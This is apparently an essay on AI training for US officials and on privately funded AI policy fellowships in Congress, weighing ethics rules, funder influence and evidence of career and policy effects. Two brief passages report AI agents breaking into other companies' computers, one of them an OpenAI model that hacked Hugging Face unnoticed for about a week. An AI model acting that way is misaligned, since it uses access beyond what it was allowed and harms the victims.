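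The course content also goes out of date. Congress passed the AI Training Act shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and an official who took the first version of the course would have heard little about agents that break into other companies' computers. An annual refresher can fix that, but lack of depth is harder to fix. After an hour on chips, an aide will know what they do and why countries compete for them, but will not be able to spot how Nvidia might design around an export rule. Experienced officials failed to prevent this in 2022. A short course can teach people when to call an expert, which helps only if one is available.

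A lack of House floor time holds up AI legislation, as does a lack of knowledge. In September 2026, ten House members, including Obernolte and Beyer, asked their leaders to move quickly on AI safety and pointed to dozens of bipartisan bills on the subject. The House was about to leave until after the elections, and Speaker Johnson sent members home a day early, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The Speaker has most of the say over floor time. Teaching more members might eventually create enough pressure to change his mind, but it would be slow.

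### Who pays and who does the teaching

Universities, nonprofits and AI companies supply much of this teaching, and all of them have their own interests. LegiStorm took its attendance figures from the disclosures that House and Senate staff file when outsiders pay for their travel. The speakers in 2026 were mostly academics, but Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, spoke at the main dinner. John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford who chairs Google's parent company, Alphabet, spoke on the last evening alongside Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom the booklet lists as a Stanford professor but who is now at Anthropic.

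Aides should hear from Huang because they will be working on laws about his chips. But he could easily meet them in Washington, so a university adds most when it pairs him with an expert who disagrees with him. Stanford also has a stake in policy, because it would receive some of the money invested in academic research. The institute's directors told the aides in their welcome letter that American leadership in AI depends on sustained investment in that research, which may well be true.

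Companies also teach officials to use the products they sell. OpenAI's agreement to supply ChatGPT to the federal government until the end of 2028 includes training and other help with adoption, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. State, local and tribal governments can also get the discounted prices. Suppliers are well placed to teach officials how to operate a product, but they are a poor choice for teaching when an agency shouldn't use it. Cheap vendor courses could appeal to Texas agencies. The state's law doesn't reserve certification for independent providers, and McGinty (2025), in *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session*, assumed that agencies would cover any costs from existing resources.

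GovAI's evening programme is free. It keeps the dinners to about $20 a head and reminds participants to ask their ethics office whether they may accept them. Ethics offices can easily regulate the price of a dinner, but they don't check the reading list, which is much more likely to affect what an official thinks about AI.

The House caucus will face the same problem when it invites developers to explain their own accidents. Developers often have the best information, but not always in time. The ten House members noted in their September letter that OpenAI had been unaware for roughly a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face. A briefing from the company during that week would have left out the attack.

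## The case against privately funded policy staff

Critics of privately funded policy staff usually agree that Congress needs people who understand AI, but they object to the source of the money. They argue that a donor with strong views on AI should not pay people who help write AI law, even if the donor never tells them what to do. A full-time colleague whose salary someone else pays is a much larger gift than the dinners that ethics offices worry about. Anyone can write to a senator, but very few people can afford to put an adviser in the senator's office for a year, and voters can't remove a donor as they can a senator.

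Tim Stretton made a version of this argument to a House committee on behalf of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, in *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*. He said fellows should avoid even the appearance of promoting a special interest. He thought it harmful for a sponsor to fund a post to push a policy view or to build relationships for later lobbying.

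He gave the example of a fellow from Sandia National Laboratories who worked for the Senate energy committee while Sandia still paid the fellow's salary. The fellow worked on a 2016 bill that referred several times to the work of the national laboratories. The fellow may have avoided those passages, but the public had no way to find out.

Critics of privately funded AI fellows have made several accusations, and the evidence for them varies a lot. They say a donor might give fellows instructions, choose people who already agree with the donor, draw Congress's attention to some subjects at the expense of others, or leave fellows hoping for the next grant.

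### Politico's investigation

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for Fortune a few days later. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running an inquiry with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young into how to regulate AI. Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently announced plans for licensing AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Homeland Security, Defense and State, and on the House Science and Senate Commerce Committees.

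Politico documented where the fellows worked and who funded them, and inferred the rest. It tied them to a network pushing Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks, and reported critics' fears that this would distract Congress from rules that would constrain technology companies sooner. Lazzaro went further and described Silicon Valley as trying to sway officials from the inside. But her summary gives no example of a bill that a fellow changed or a rule that a senator dropped on a fellow's advice.

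She also called the influence covert, which seems too strong. Open Philanthropy had published the names and host offices of its first class, including Max Katz's post with Heinrich, so voters could have found out, though probably few looked.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied that the foundation had a say in screening, training or placing Horizon's fellows, according to The New American, a right-wing magazine that was otherwise hostile to the network. He said that Horizon was a separate organisation, which had worked as a consultant to the foundation when the fellowship began, until it could set up its own legal entity and pay fellows directly. That answers the charge that Open Philanthropy picked individual fellows for individual senators, but not the complaint that one foundation's money made so many of the posts possible.

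### The Washington Examiner's reports

Two years later the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* looked for evidence of what the fellows had worked on. Many effective altruists support controls on exporting advanced chips to China, and two of Horizon's own profiles of its fellows mentioned them. One fellow had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other, a data scientist, had researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Both received offers to stay in government.

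Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had also hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones when buying the best chips. His office didn't respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, but that proves little either way. National security hawks favour export controls for their own reasons, according to the same report, so Banks could easily have written the bill without the fellow's help.

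Horizon's funding is better documented. Open Philanthropy gave it its first $2.9 million. Good Ventures, another foundation run by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, gave it $11.8 million in 2023. Millions more came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on gifts from wealthy people who hold accounts there.

Stretton told the newspaper that the AI industry was inserting its staffers into Congress, where they could write the industry's own rules. That description doesn't fit this case very well. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, but the bill the newspaper linked to a Horizon fellow would restrict Nvidia's sales. A donor who wants to limit an industry raises a different problem from a company protecting its profits.

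The two problems overlap more if an AI developer's friends are among the donors. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) reported for the same newspaper that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI's possible harms. This extends the complaint about funders from people who help write laws to groups that try to influence public opinion on AI. If the report is right, readers of those warnings should know about the connection, because Anthropic would benefit financially from rules that hurt its competitors more than they hurt Anthropic.

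### Instruction, selection, agenda and dependence

Direct instruction is the form of funder influence with the least evidence. Neither Lazzaro nor the Washington Examiner gives a case of a funder telling a fellow what to write, and Horizon says that the host organisation drives all of a fellow's work. Defenders are right that nobody has shown such a case, but the critics' objection never depended on one.

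There is more reason to suspect that the programmes select like-minded people. Open Philanthropy's 2021 launch notice tied the fellowship to its longtermist priorities. Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes both came from CSET, whose founder, Jason Matheny, once sat on Horizon's advisory board. A programme can end up with like-minded fellows without asking applicants about their views, because people hear about it from friends who share their worries.

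Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideology. A source close to the institute told the newspaper that, from socialising with fellows, they had the impression that fellows hold a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism. Some fellows have also published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. So the fellows don't all agree, but a few essays can't show what most of them think. An anonymous survey of fellows and rejected applicants would be a much better test.

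Donors do influence the agenda by paying for specialists in AI and biotechnology rather than in housing or labour law, so an office that wants free help gets it on the donors' subjects. Donors are open about this, and it is hard to object to unless one thinks Congress already gives AI too much attention. Critics quoted in Politico made a stronger accusation, that work on catastrophic risk displaces rules against present harms such as discrimination. Evidence for that would be an office that neglected such a rule after a fellow arrived. The export-control cases don't support the accusation, because those controls were already limiting Nvidia's sales in 2022.

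Licensing is a better example for the critics. The AI researcher Deborah Raji argued, in remarks relayed by The New American, that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime and that it would entrench existing monopolies. She may well be right about the effect. She also claimed that Open Philanthropy wanted licensing because it would favour firms in its network, but the effect alone doesn't establish that motive. People who fear that a model could help someone build a biological weapon have a separate reason to want licensing.

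The last accusation is that fellows depend on future funding, because their posts are short and they need another job within a year. Horizon decides who gets a second term, and Coefficient Giving offers grants for career changes, so a fellow has some reason not to annoy either of them. Horizon has an even stronger reason to please a donor who gave it $11.8 million in one year. No fellow in these reports describes softening a memo to protect a grant, but people who censor themselves rarely leave evidence. The incentive weakens once a fellow takes a permanent government job and no longer needs Horizon's money, although the Washington Examiner presents such jobs as a sign of Horizon's lasting influence.

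### What the ethics rules allow

Both Lazzaro and the Washington Examiner trace the legality of these posts to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which provides for temporary postings between federal agencies and outside organisations. But in Congress, each chamber's ethics rules matter more. Both chambers forbid private subsidies for official work, and in 1977 a House committee extended the ban to donated services. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) makes an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and do not give special interests an undue advantage. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* sets a similar test, and the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* contains the reporting rule.

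| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Work a fellow may not do | Anything that directly or indirectly benefits the sponsor, beyond what the fellow learns | Issues related to the funder's interests |
| Written promise to follow the rules | Recommended | Required for more than 90 days' full-time work |
| Report on who pays and how much | None in the manual's section on fellows | Required at the start, every quarter and at the end, for stays of more than four weeks |
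| Position of an outside-paid fellow | Not a House employee, so House rules technically cannot be enforced against the fellow | Must follow the same code of conduct as Senate employees |

Senate fellows who serve more than 60 days and earn at least $150,160 a year (the 2025 threshold) must also disclose their personal finances. This rule would cover Horizon's senior fellows, who earn $190,000 or more, but not its standard fellows or any TechCongress fellows, who earn less than the threshold.

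These rules seem to have been written with companies in mind. In one of the House manual's examples, a scientist paid by a pharmaceutical company may join the Science Committee's staff as long as she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit her employer. Neither chamber's text settles how to apply the rule to a philanthropist who will make no money from an AI law but cares a great deal what is in it. If a donor's convictions count as an interest, a Horizon fellow in the Senate could hardly work on AI at all, but if only money counts, the rules don't address the critics' main objection.

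One passage of the Senate guidance applies the ban to fellows whose money comes mainly from a single company, individual or industry, but a later one applies it to any outside funder. Horizon says it has many donors across the political spectrum. Under the narrower wording, whether the ban covers Horizon's fellows could depend on whether Moskovitz and his wife still supply most of its budget.

It is also doubtful that these fellowships meet the educational test. Stretton insists that fellowships exist to teach the fellow rather than to give Congress free labour. But Horizon and TechCongress raise money by citing Congress's lack of expertise, and their fellows draft bills and prepare hearings as permanent staff do. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* itself says that fellows function as staff. An earlier POGO investigation found a fellow who stayed almost four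 years at $120,000 a year, close to the most the Senate could then pay anyone, and it is hard to believe he was still there mainly to learn.

### How well Congress enforces them

In 2018, POGO compared AAAS's alumni directory with the Senate's files. The directory listed 230 Senate placements from 2008 to 2018, and only 30% of them had both required forms on file. That share had risen to half by 2017–18. Among the reports that Senate fellows did file between April 2016 and July 2018, about 14% left out who was paying. Anyone who wanted to read the reports had to visit the Senate's records office in person, and the House kept no such records.

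These findings predate Horizon, and offices may have improved since. But even a correctly completed form can omit the original donor. Four fellows correctly named the Asian Pacific American Institute for Congressional Studies as their sponsor, and the institute's sponsors included Coca-Cola and the American Petroleum Institute. POGO found no rule requiring such a programme to disclose its funders. A Senate form for a Horizon fellow could likewise name only Horizon.

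Stretton wanted the House to adopt the Senate's reporting rule, and both chambers to put the forms online and enforce their rules. He also wanted former fellows to wait a year before lobbying the office where they served. He offered POGO's own past fellowship as a model. POGO published each fellow's stipend and supervising office, talked to fellows only about pay, personnel problems and administration, and barred them from work that could benefit POGO. Horizon or TechCongress could easily adopt the first two practices. The third is harder to copy, because an AI policy nonprofit would have no reason to place fellows who had to avoid everything its donors cared about.

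### What supporters reply

Supporters point out that offices take fellows voluntarily, direct their work and can ignore their advice. By 2025, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. These points are a good reply to the claim that donors run the offices, but they are less convincing as a reply to concerns about selection, because offices choose among candidates the nonprofit has already chosen.

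Other fields have used the same model for decades. AAAS has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, and few people describe them as an influence operation. Still, POGO's worst examples come from those older programmes. The American Nuclear Society paid Benjamin Reinke $60,000 while he worked on the same 2016 energy bill as the Sandia fellow. The society had lobbied for a nuclear measure that the Senate added to the bill, and it later endorsed the bill. POGO did not accuse the society of deliberately using him to manipulate the legislation, and the society said it kept its fellows at arm's length. The long history shows that Congress accepts outside-paid fellows, but it is weak evidence that the arrangement is harmless.

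For many supporters, the most important reply is that fellows help offices scrutinise what lobbyists send them. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, by Lazzaro's count, almost six times what Good Ventures gave Horizon the following year. The Senate Ethics Committee lets outside organisations volunteer research and even drafts of legislative language. An office that gave up its fellow would therefore still receive the companies' drafts, but might have nobody who could spot their flaws. Fellows told David Shorr that they were especially useful when offices received such material.

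A critic can answer that staff know whom a lobbyist represents, and so how much to discount what the lobbyist says, whereas a fellow advises them as a colleague. That is a reason to tell everyone in the office, and the public, who pays the fellow, but it isn't obviously a reason to have no fellow, unless the office can get the same help from someone on the public payroll.

### Paying for experts with public money

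House offices lost 3,040 staff positions between 1979 and 2015, and the Senate lost 35, according to Brookings figures that POGO cites. Stretton wants Congress to spend more on expert staff so that it doesn't have to rely on outsiders.

Hiring AI specialists for Congress would cost little by federal standards. One in each of the 535 members' offices, at Horizon's standard salary of $130,000, would cost about $70 million a year before benefits, roughly what the five technology companies spent on lobbying in 2022. Recruiting 535 specialists would be harder than paying them, and most personal offices don't have enough AI work to keep one busy. A team shared across offices would need far fewer people.

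Congress had a team like that in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995. Its staff wrote long studies of technical questions for committees, under a board of senators and representatives split equally between the parties. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has had a science and technology team doing similar work since 2019. Such teams suit questions that stay open for a year or two. An aide who needs to know within days whether a company's testimony is misleading needs someone to call, so a revived office would have to answer quick questions as well as write reports.

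Publicly funded experts would face pressure too. An aide who contradicts the member of Congress they work for can lose their job, and a new Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment within a year of taking control. But voters can at least see who made those decisions.

The House already employs some technical experts at its AI Center, which opened in 2024. They mostly help Congress use AI, so a member deciding whether to vote for a licensing bill would need advice from someone else. The Committee on House Administration's *Subcommittee on Modernization & Innovation Announces Launch of House AI Innovators Pipeline* (2026) describes a programme in which the Center's experts mentor staff who want to build software for their offices. First Branch Forecast's *Pipelines and Plans* describes the results as workplace apps and tools.

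### Nathaniel Moran's AI fellow

Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who co-chairs the new AI caucus, is himself recruiting an AI fellow for his personal office in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is...*, reports that no House member appears to employ anyone who works only on AI. Moran told her that his fellow will work only on AI, alongside the legislative staff. He wants someone with expertise in AI, policy research or national security.

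Moran's office should have plenty of AI policy work. In June 2026 he introduced a bill that would require leading AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, and in July he co-sponsored another that would require them to keep the ability to shut down their models. He doesn't sit on the committees that handle most major AI legislation, so he has less access to those committees' specialists than their members do.

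Irwin doesn't say who will pay the fellow, and the job title doesn't settle it, because the House pays some fellows itself, including those in its programme for wounded veterans. The House Ethics Committee counts these fellows as employees, but not those paid from outside. Under the committee's manual, an organisation with no ties to a congressional office should run any outside fellowship, and a member may not raise money to fill a place in his own office. Moran created this post and is filling it himself, so it looks more like a House job than a donor's placement. If so, it would be a small example of the publicly funded staff that critics want. If a nonprofit is paying, Moran will need to keep the fellow away from work that benefits the sponsor, a rule he should know well because he sits on the Ethics Committee.

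## Whether fellowships change careers and policy

Donors who pay for fellowships assume that the fellows would otherwise be doing something else. Critics of private funding similarly assume that fellows change something, or they would have little to object to. The usual evidence is the share of former fellows who now work in policy, which Horizon puts at over 90% for its own program, according to the call for applicants that Binghamton University reprinted.

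That share doesn't measure the programme's effect, because many of the fellows would probably have found policy jobs by another route. People apply to Horizon because they want to work in policy, and Horizon picks the ones it thinks will be good at it. The programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose 90 out of 100 former fellows work in policy. The programme changed 10 careers if 80 of those fellows would have worked in policy anyway, but 70 if only 20 would have.

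No one can observe the same person both with and without a fellowship, so the next best way to estimate its effect is to follow people who nearly became fellows and compare them with those who did.

### Fellows and finalists compared

The People Lab, a research group at Harvard Kennedy School, has made that comparison for four American programmes, none of them an AI programme. Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025), in *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, followed 2,141 people from 17 cohorts of applicants. The Presidential Management Fellows Program brought people with graduate degrees into federal agencies. Govern For America places recent graduates in state and local government, Foster America works with child-welfare agencies, and the Public Rights Project places lawyers in public bodies.

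The comparison group consisted of finalists who didn't become fellows. Depending on the programme, they either got no offer or never got a placement. The researchers took career histories from Revelio Labs, a database that draws on public professional profiles. The histories covered the ten years before each person's application and up to nine years after it.

They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed, because more of the fellows than the finalists may have had government experience to begin with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of fellows and 15% of finalists worked in government before applying, and that 70% and 35% did afterwards. The fellows' share rose by 50 percentage points and the finalists' by 20. The method assumes that the fellows' share would also have risen by 20 points without the fellowship, so the estimated effect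 is the remaining 30 points. Sciepura, Wall and Linos (2025), who published the journal version under the same title, used a "staggered" form of the method, which allows for cohorts that started in different years.

The measured gap was also 30 percentage points. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were that much more likely than finalists to hold a federal, state or local government job. The gap then shrank, but it was still statistically significant eight years after the fellowship began, which was six or seven years after the one- or two-year posts ended. The researchers found no sign that fellows were simply more likely to have a job of any kind, or less likely to be studying. Finalists were 12 points more likely to be in education or academia, 7 points more likely to be in professional services such as consulting or law, and 6 points more likely to be in other private-sector jobs.

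Many finalists still ended up in government. Some 57% of them worked there at some point in the years after the fellowship period. A programme that chose people this keen and then did nothing for them could therefore still report that most of its alumni had worked in government. (The 57% covers any time in those years and the 30 points covers a single year, so it makes no sense to subtract one from the other.)

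Elizabeth Linos, who directs the People Lab, thinks the difference is a matter of access rather than motivation. Federal hiring takes 98 days on average, more than twice as long as hiring in the private sector. In an interview with Harvard Kennedy School, she said that fellowships let people apply once instead of dozens of times, join a group of peers and gain some prestige. That is plausible, but The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?* can't separate these explanations and leaves the question to later research. If the simpler application accounts for most of the effect, governments could get much of the benefit by simplifying their own hiring.

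The 30-point estimate also depends on the assumption that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the fellowship, which nobody can fully check. The method removes constant differences between them, such as a lasting preference for public service, but not an advantage that only starts to matter around the time of selection. If interviewers were good at spotting people who were about to become excellent officials, other government employers might have hired those people anyway, and the estimate would be too high. Finalists without a placement raise a similar problem, because some may have failed to impress agencies and others may have taken a better offer elsewhere. Data from public profiles also leave out anyone who doesn't have one.

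Even with these weaknesses, the study is far better evidence than any AI policy fellowship has published about itself.

### What the result would mean for 35 AI fellows

Horizon planned to place 35 fellows in 2026. If the People Lab's estimate carried over to them, about ten more of them (30% of 35) would hold government jobs in the year after the fellowship than if they had never taken part. If 25 of the 35 were in government that year, about 15 would have been there anyway, and Horizon could take credit for the other ten. This difference would shrink over the following years, as some fellows left government and others reached the point when they would have entered it without the fellowship.

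There are good reasons to doubt that the estimate applies to Horizon. Horizon sends some fellows to think tanks, and a think-tank job wouldn't count as government employment in the study. Some of the four programmes let an agency hire a fellow directly at the end, whereas a congressional office has to pay the salary from a small budget. The journal article covers early-career professionals, but Horizon now takes senior people too.

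Pay could increase or reduce the fellowship's effect. An AI engineer who can earn far more at a company may be less likely than a social worker or a public-interest lawyer to enter government without the fellowship, which would increase its effect. But the engineer also has a stronger reason to leave when the year ends.

Government has also changed. The study covers 19 years of careers, most from before the federal cuts of 2025, and the Trump administration has since dismantled the Presidential Management Fellows Program. A fellow who finishes in 2027 may be as keen and well prepared as earlier fellows but find that the agency isn't hiring.

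Ten additional careers could add fewer than ten experts to government, because some former fellows may take posts that other qualified applicants would have filled. In those cases, the government gains only the difference between the two applicants. It gains more when the office would otherwise have left the post empty or hired someone who knew nothing about AI. The People Lab studied what happened to applicants, so its results can't show which of these is more common.

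### The programmes' own figures

None of the AI programmes publishes a comparison with its finalists. What they do publish is hard to compare, because each counts something different.

| Programme | What it reports | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| TechCongress | 30 of 123 fellows | Becoming full-time congressional staff |
| TechCongress | Two-thirds of graduates | Moving into public service or a nonprofit |
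| Horizon | Over 90% of alumni | Moving into a full-time role in policy or government |
| GovAI | About 60% of alumni | Having a longer-term AI governance job a year later |
| BlueDot | "Hundreds" of more than 7,000 people trained | Working at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the UK's AI Security Institute |

TechCongress's first figure, which works out at 24%, is the narrowest and the most useful because a reader can tell exactly what it means. If the 123 includes the 14 fellows who were still serving when TechCongress published the figure, the share among those who had finished was nearer 28%. Travis Moore, TechCongress's founder, gave the two-thirds figure in an interview with Roll Call. It would include someone who went to a nonprofit that has nothing to do with policy.

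The success rate that the Horizon Institute for Public Service reports for its fellowship depends on which outcomes it counts. Its 2025 advertisement, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, stated that more than 90% of alumni had moved into full-time roles in policy and government, and that 100% had gone into policy, public service or graduate programmes. Someone who left for a doctorate counts as a success only by the second measure. A later Horizon job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*, claimed only that "a large majority" stay in policy and public service.

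Founders Pledge evaluated Horizon for its donors when Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows. It interviewed several current and former fellows, along with other people in Washington policy. All the fellows interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, and all planned to stay. Everyone who had finished the fellowship by then was still in policy or public service. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence, but it recommended Horizon as one of the best bets in the field.

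Unlike the 90% figure, the interviews provide some evidence of what fellows would have done without the fellowship. But interviewees could only guess, and a fellow who is grateful for a good year will probably guess in Horizon's favour. Founders Pledge doesn't say how it chose whom to interview.

ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, relies on similar evidence. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* quotes twelve of the programme's more than 200 fellows. One thought it highly likely that they wouldn't have their current job without the fellowship. That may be true, but ERA chose which fellows to quote, and even a programme with a small average effect will have changed a few people's careers.

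GovAI's 60% figure is at least always measured a year after the fellowship, so newer and older cohorts can be compared. Its other publications mostly list where fellows went. For 2025, GovAI names Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK's AI Security Institute, and its *Summer Fellowship 2025* adds other AI companies, think tanks and universities. These lists show that such moves are possible but not how common they are.

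BlueDot Impact's "hundreds" are a small share of 7,000, and two of the three employers it names are AI companies, so the figure is weak evidence about government. In its *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, BlueDot says that measuring its effect directly is very hard, so it uses substitutes such as attendance, students' ratings of the reading, and how well students feel they understand it.

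The organisers of a 2022 BlueDot course, which covered technical AI safety rather than governance, tried to estimate its counterfactual effect. Of the 342 people they accepted, 18 were already working on AI safety. By the follow-up, 123 were doing so roughly full-time, an increase of 105. Only 20 of these 105 had shown no interest in such a career on their application forms, and the organisers believed that most of the 20 would not have entered the field without the course. The other 85 had already been planning to enter it, though the course may have helped them do so sooner.

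The 36% of students who went on to work in AI safety is therefore an overstatement of the course's effect, since it turned at most about 6% of students towards the field. The course may still have been good value. It cost £440 a student, so if all 20 changed direction because of it, each career change cost about £7,500. The organisers were evaluating their own work, but they were right to ask whether students had changed direction because of the course.

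### When several programmes claim the same person

Claire Dennis was an ERA fellow in 2023, then a research scholar at GovAI, and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. ERA features her among its successes, and GovAI could reasonably do the same, but if both took full credit, her career would be counted twice.

Doing more than one fellowship is fairly common. A hand count of public profiles found 647 current and former fellows from nine AI safety and governance programmes, including GovAI, IAPS and ERA. Of these, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship; 12.4% had done one before and 11.1% did one afterwards. The share who went on to a further fellowship was 10.2% at GovAI and 20.2% at ERA. Thirteen people had moved directly between those two programmes.

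Three months may be too short to change fields, so a second fellowship isn't necessarily a bad sign. Someone who moves from a general research programme to one in Washington is probably making progress. It looks worse if people take another fellowship because they can't find a job. The profiles don't give people's reasons, and they include people still in their first fellowship, so the 11.1% will rise as more of them finish.

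The count also probably covers only a third to a half of all alumni, because it includes only those who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. A third of the profiles come from MATS, which mainly trains technical researchers, and only 12 come from IAPS. A quick estimate from the same profiles found about 80% of alumni still working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits, but it used no formal definition of AI safety work. People who have left the field are also less likely to keep an old fellowship on their profile, which would inflate the 80% figure.

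### A study the programmes could run

*Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an audit of 17 programmes by an evaluation specialist with no stake in them, criticises the field for funding training at this scale without knowing whether it works. The specialist accepts that most of the programmes are new and short, and that their staff may feel too busy to evaluate them. But some evaluations need few resources because they are retrospective. FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes* describes a report on government technology fellowships that also called for more research into their results.

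Horizon could copy the People Lab's design without waiting for new cohorts. It presumably still has the names of the finalists it turned down, and most will have public profiles. If it compared its first 80 fellows with 80 rejected finalists, chance alone could move the difference by about 15 percentage points in either direction. A sample that size would clearly show an effect as large as the People Lab's, but not one of ten points.

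TechCongress has a longer history, so it could track its fellows' outcomes over a longer period. GovAI turns away thousands of people a year and could compare its fellows with some of them. It would have to use the few who came close to being selected, because most of its 18,000 applicants did not.

### Bills and reports that fellows worked on

A fellowship's effects on careers are easier to study than its effects on policy. The best-documented AI case of an effect on policy is the PREPARED for AI Act, the government purchasing bill that Allison Jia helped to revise. Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who then chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, sponsored the bill. Stanford HAI traces the bill partly to a hearing that an earlier Stanford fellow, Liana Keesing, helped to organise.

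Jia's case offers a particular change, the definition she persuaded her colleagues to rewrite. But Peters chose the subject, and another aide might have spotted the same problem. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, so the better definition never bound any agency.

TechCongress' *Our Impact* credits fellows with helping to draft a House report on competition among technology companies, published in October 2020, and Victoria Houed has said that she helped write it. The subcommittee that produced the report had opened its investigation in June 2019, about six months before Houed arrived in Congress, and the report ran to roughly 450 pages. TechCongress doesn't identify which parts fellows wrote. It also lists the subcommittee among the offices that have hosted its fellows, so Houed may not have been the only one involved. We can be fairly confident that fellows did some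 of the work, but not that the report would have reached different conclusions without them.

TechCongress also says that fellows contributed to the National Secure Data Service Act, which set up a secure way for federal agencies to share data while protecting privacy. Joe Biden signed it in 2022 as part of the much larger CHIPS and Science Act. Unlike Jia's bill, it became law and could have real effects, but the public account of the fellows' role is much less detailed, and TechCongress doesn't name the fellows, the offices they worked in or the clauses they contributed to.

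TechCongress's claims about its fellows' influence vary in strength. It says fellows "supported" a 2023 bill by Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar that would have made companies assess the impact of their AI systems, and "helped organize" the Senate hearing at which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified. It makes a much stronger claim about the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which bans imports from the Chinese region of Xinjiang, listing "driving enactment" of the law among its fellows' contributions. Both chambers passed that law with almost no opposition. A fellow may well have kept the bill moving and settled disputes over its text, but a bill with that much support had many other people working to pass it.

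Some of the clearest contributions are software tools unrelated to regulating technology. TechCongress credits its fellows with creating Quill, which the House now uses to sign documents electronically, and a system for submitting bills online. Credit for software is easier to assign because a few people build it and everyone can see whether it works.

It is hard to judge fellows by the federal AI laws they helped to pass, because few federal AI laws exist. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated in June, lists one enacted measure, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent. The law firm selects the topics it follows, so other AI provisions may have passed inside larger bills.

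### How far credit can go

Crediting a fellow with a policy change requires showing that the fellow did the work, that the work changed the text, and that nobody else in the office would have done the same. The change must then make it into law and improve something. Jia's case meets the first two conditions. The Secure Data Service Act became law, but without details of the fellows' work, it is impossible to check whether they changed the text or whether someone else would have done the same. Lars Erik Schonander's data analysis for Senator Ernst may come closest to meeting all the conditions, because he had a skill that the office lacked.

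These accounts also leave out some of a fellow's most valuable work. An aide who persuades a senator to drop a badly written clause has improved the law, but the clause never appears in public, so no programme can list the aide's contribution.

Counting enacted bills wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose that 2% of bills become law and that having a fellow work on a bill doubles its chances to 4%, an enormous effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with a standard statistical test, an evaluator would need more than 1,100 bills with a fellow and as many without. The programmes will not reach that number for decades. An evaluator would do better to examine things that happen often, such as the questions members ask at hearings or the definitions in the bills they introduce. The Pennsylvania State University group did something similar when it coded the text of bills to see whether they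 drew on research.

Horizon may already have a comparison group for such a study. It says most of its fellows receive several offers, so for most placements at least one other office wanted the same person and didn't get them. Reviewers could read the AI bills and hearing questions from both groups of offices without knowing which ones had a fellow. They would also need each office's record from before the fellow arrived, since fellows probably prefer offices that are already busy with AI.

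## What arms control and biosecurity training programmes achieved

AI policy fellowships are too new for anyone to see what their alumni do over twenty years, but arms control and biosecurity programmes have a longer record. In both fields, donors and governments trained experts, the experts tried to change policy, and some of the donors later left. Researchers clearly helped write and pass one important law, but other efforts failed. Nobody seems to have compared fellows in these fields with rejected finalists, as the People Lab did for government fellowships.

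### How arms control got its experts

In 1961 Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which advised the president and took part in negotiations. Its director, Gerard Smith, led the American side in the first talks with the Soviet Union on limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The agency lasted until 1999, when the Clinton administration merged it into the State Department. So for 38 years, people who trained in arms control could apply to a government agency that worked almost entirely in their field.

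By the early 1970s, the scientists who had advised the government since the Second World War were ageing. Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, and McGeorge Bundy, who ran the Ford Foundation, worried that nobody would replace them. In 1973, Ford began funding university centres, including one at Harvard, to train successors. In 1977 it gave Harvard another $4 million, partly as a permanent endowment, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A $4 Million Vote of Confidence*. More than 400 research fellows passed through the Harvard centre, now called the Belfer Center, in its first 25 years.

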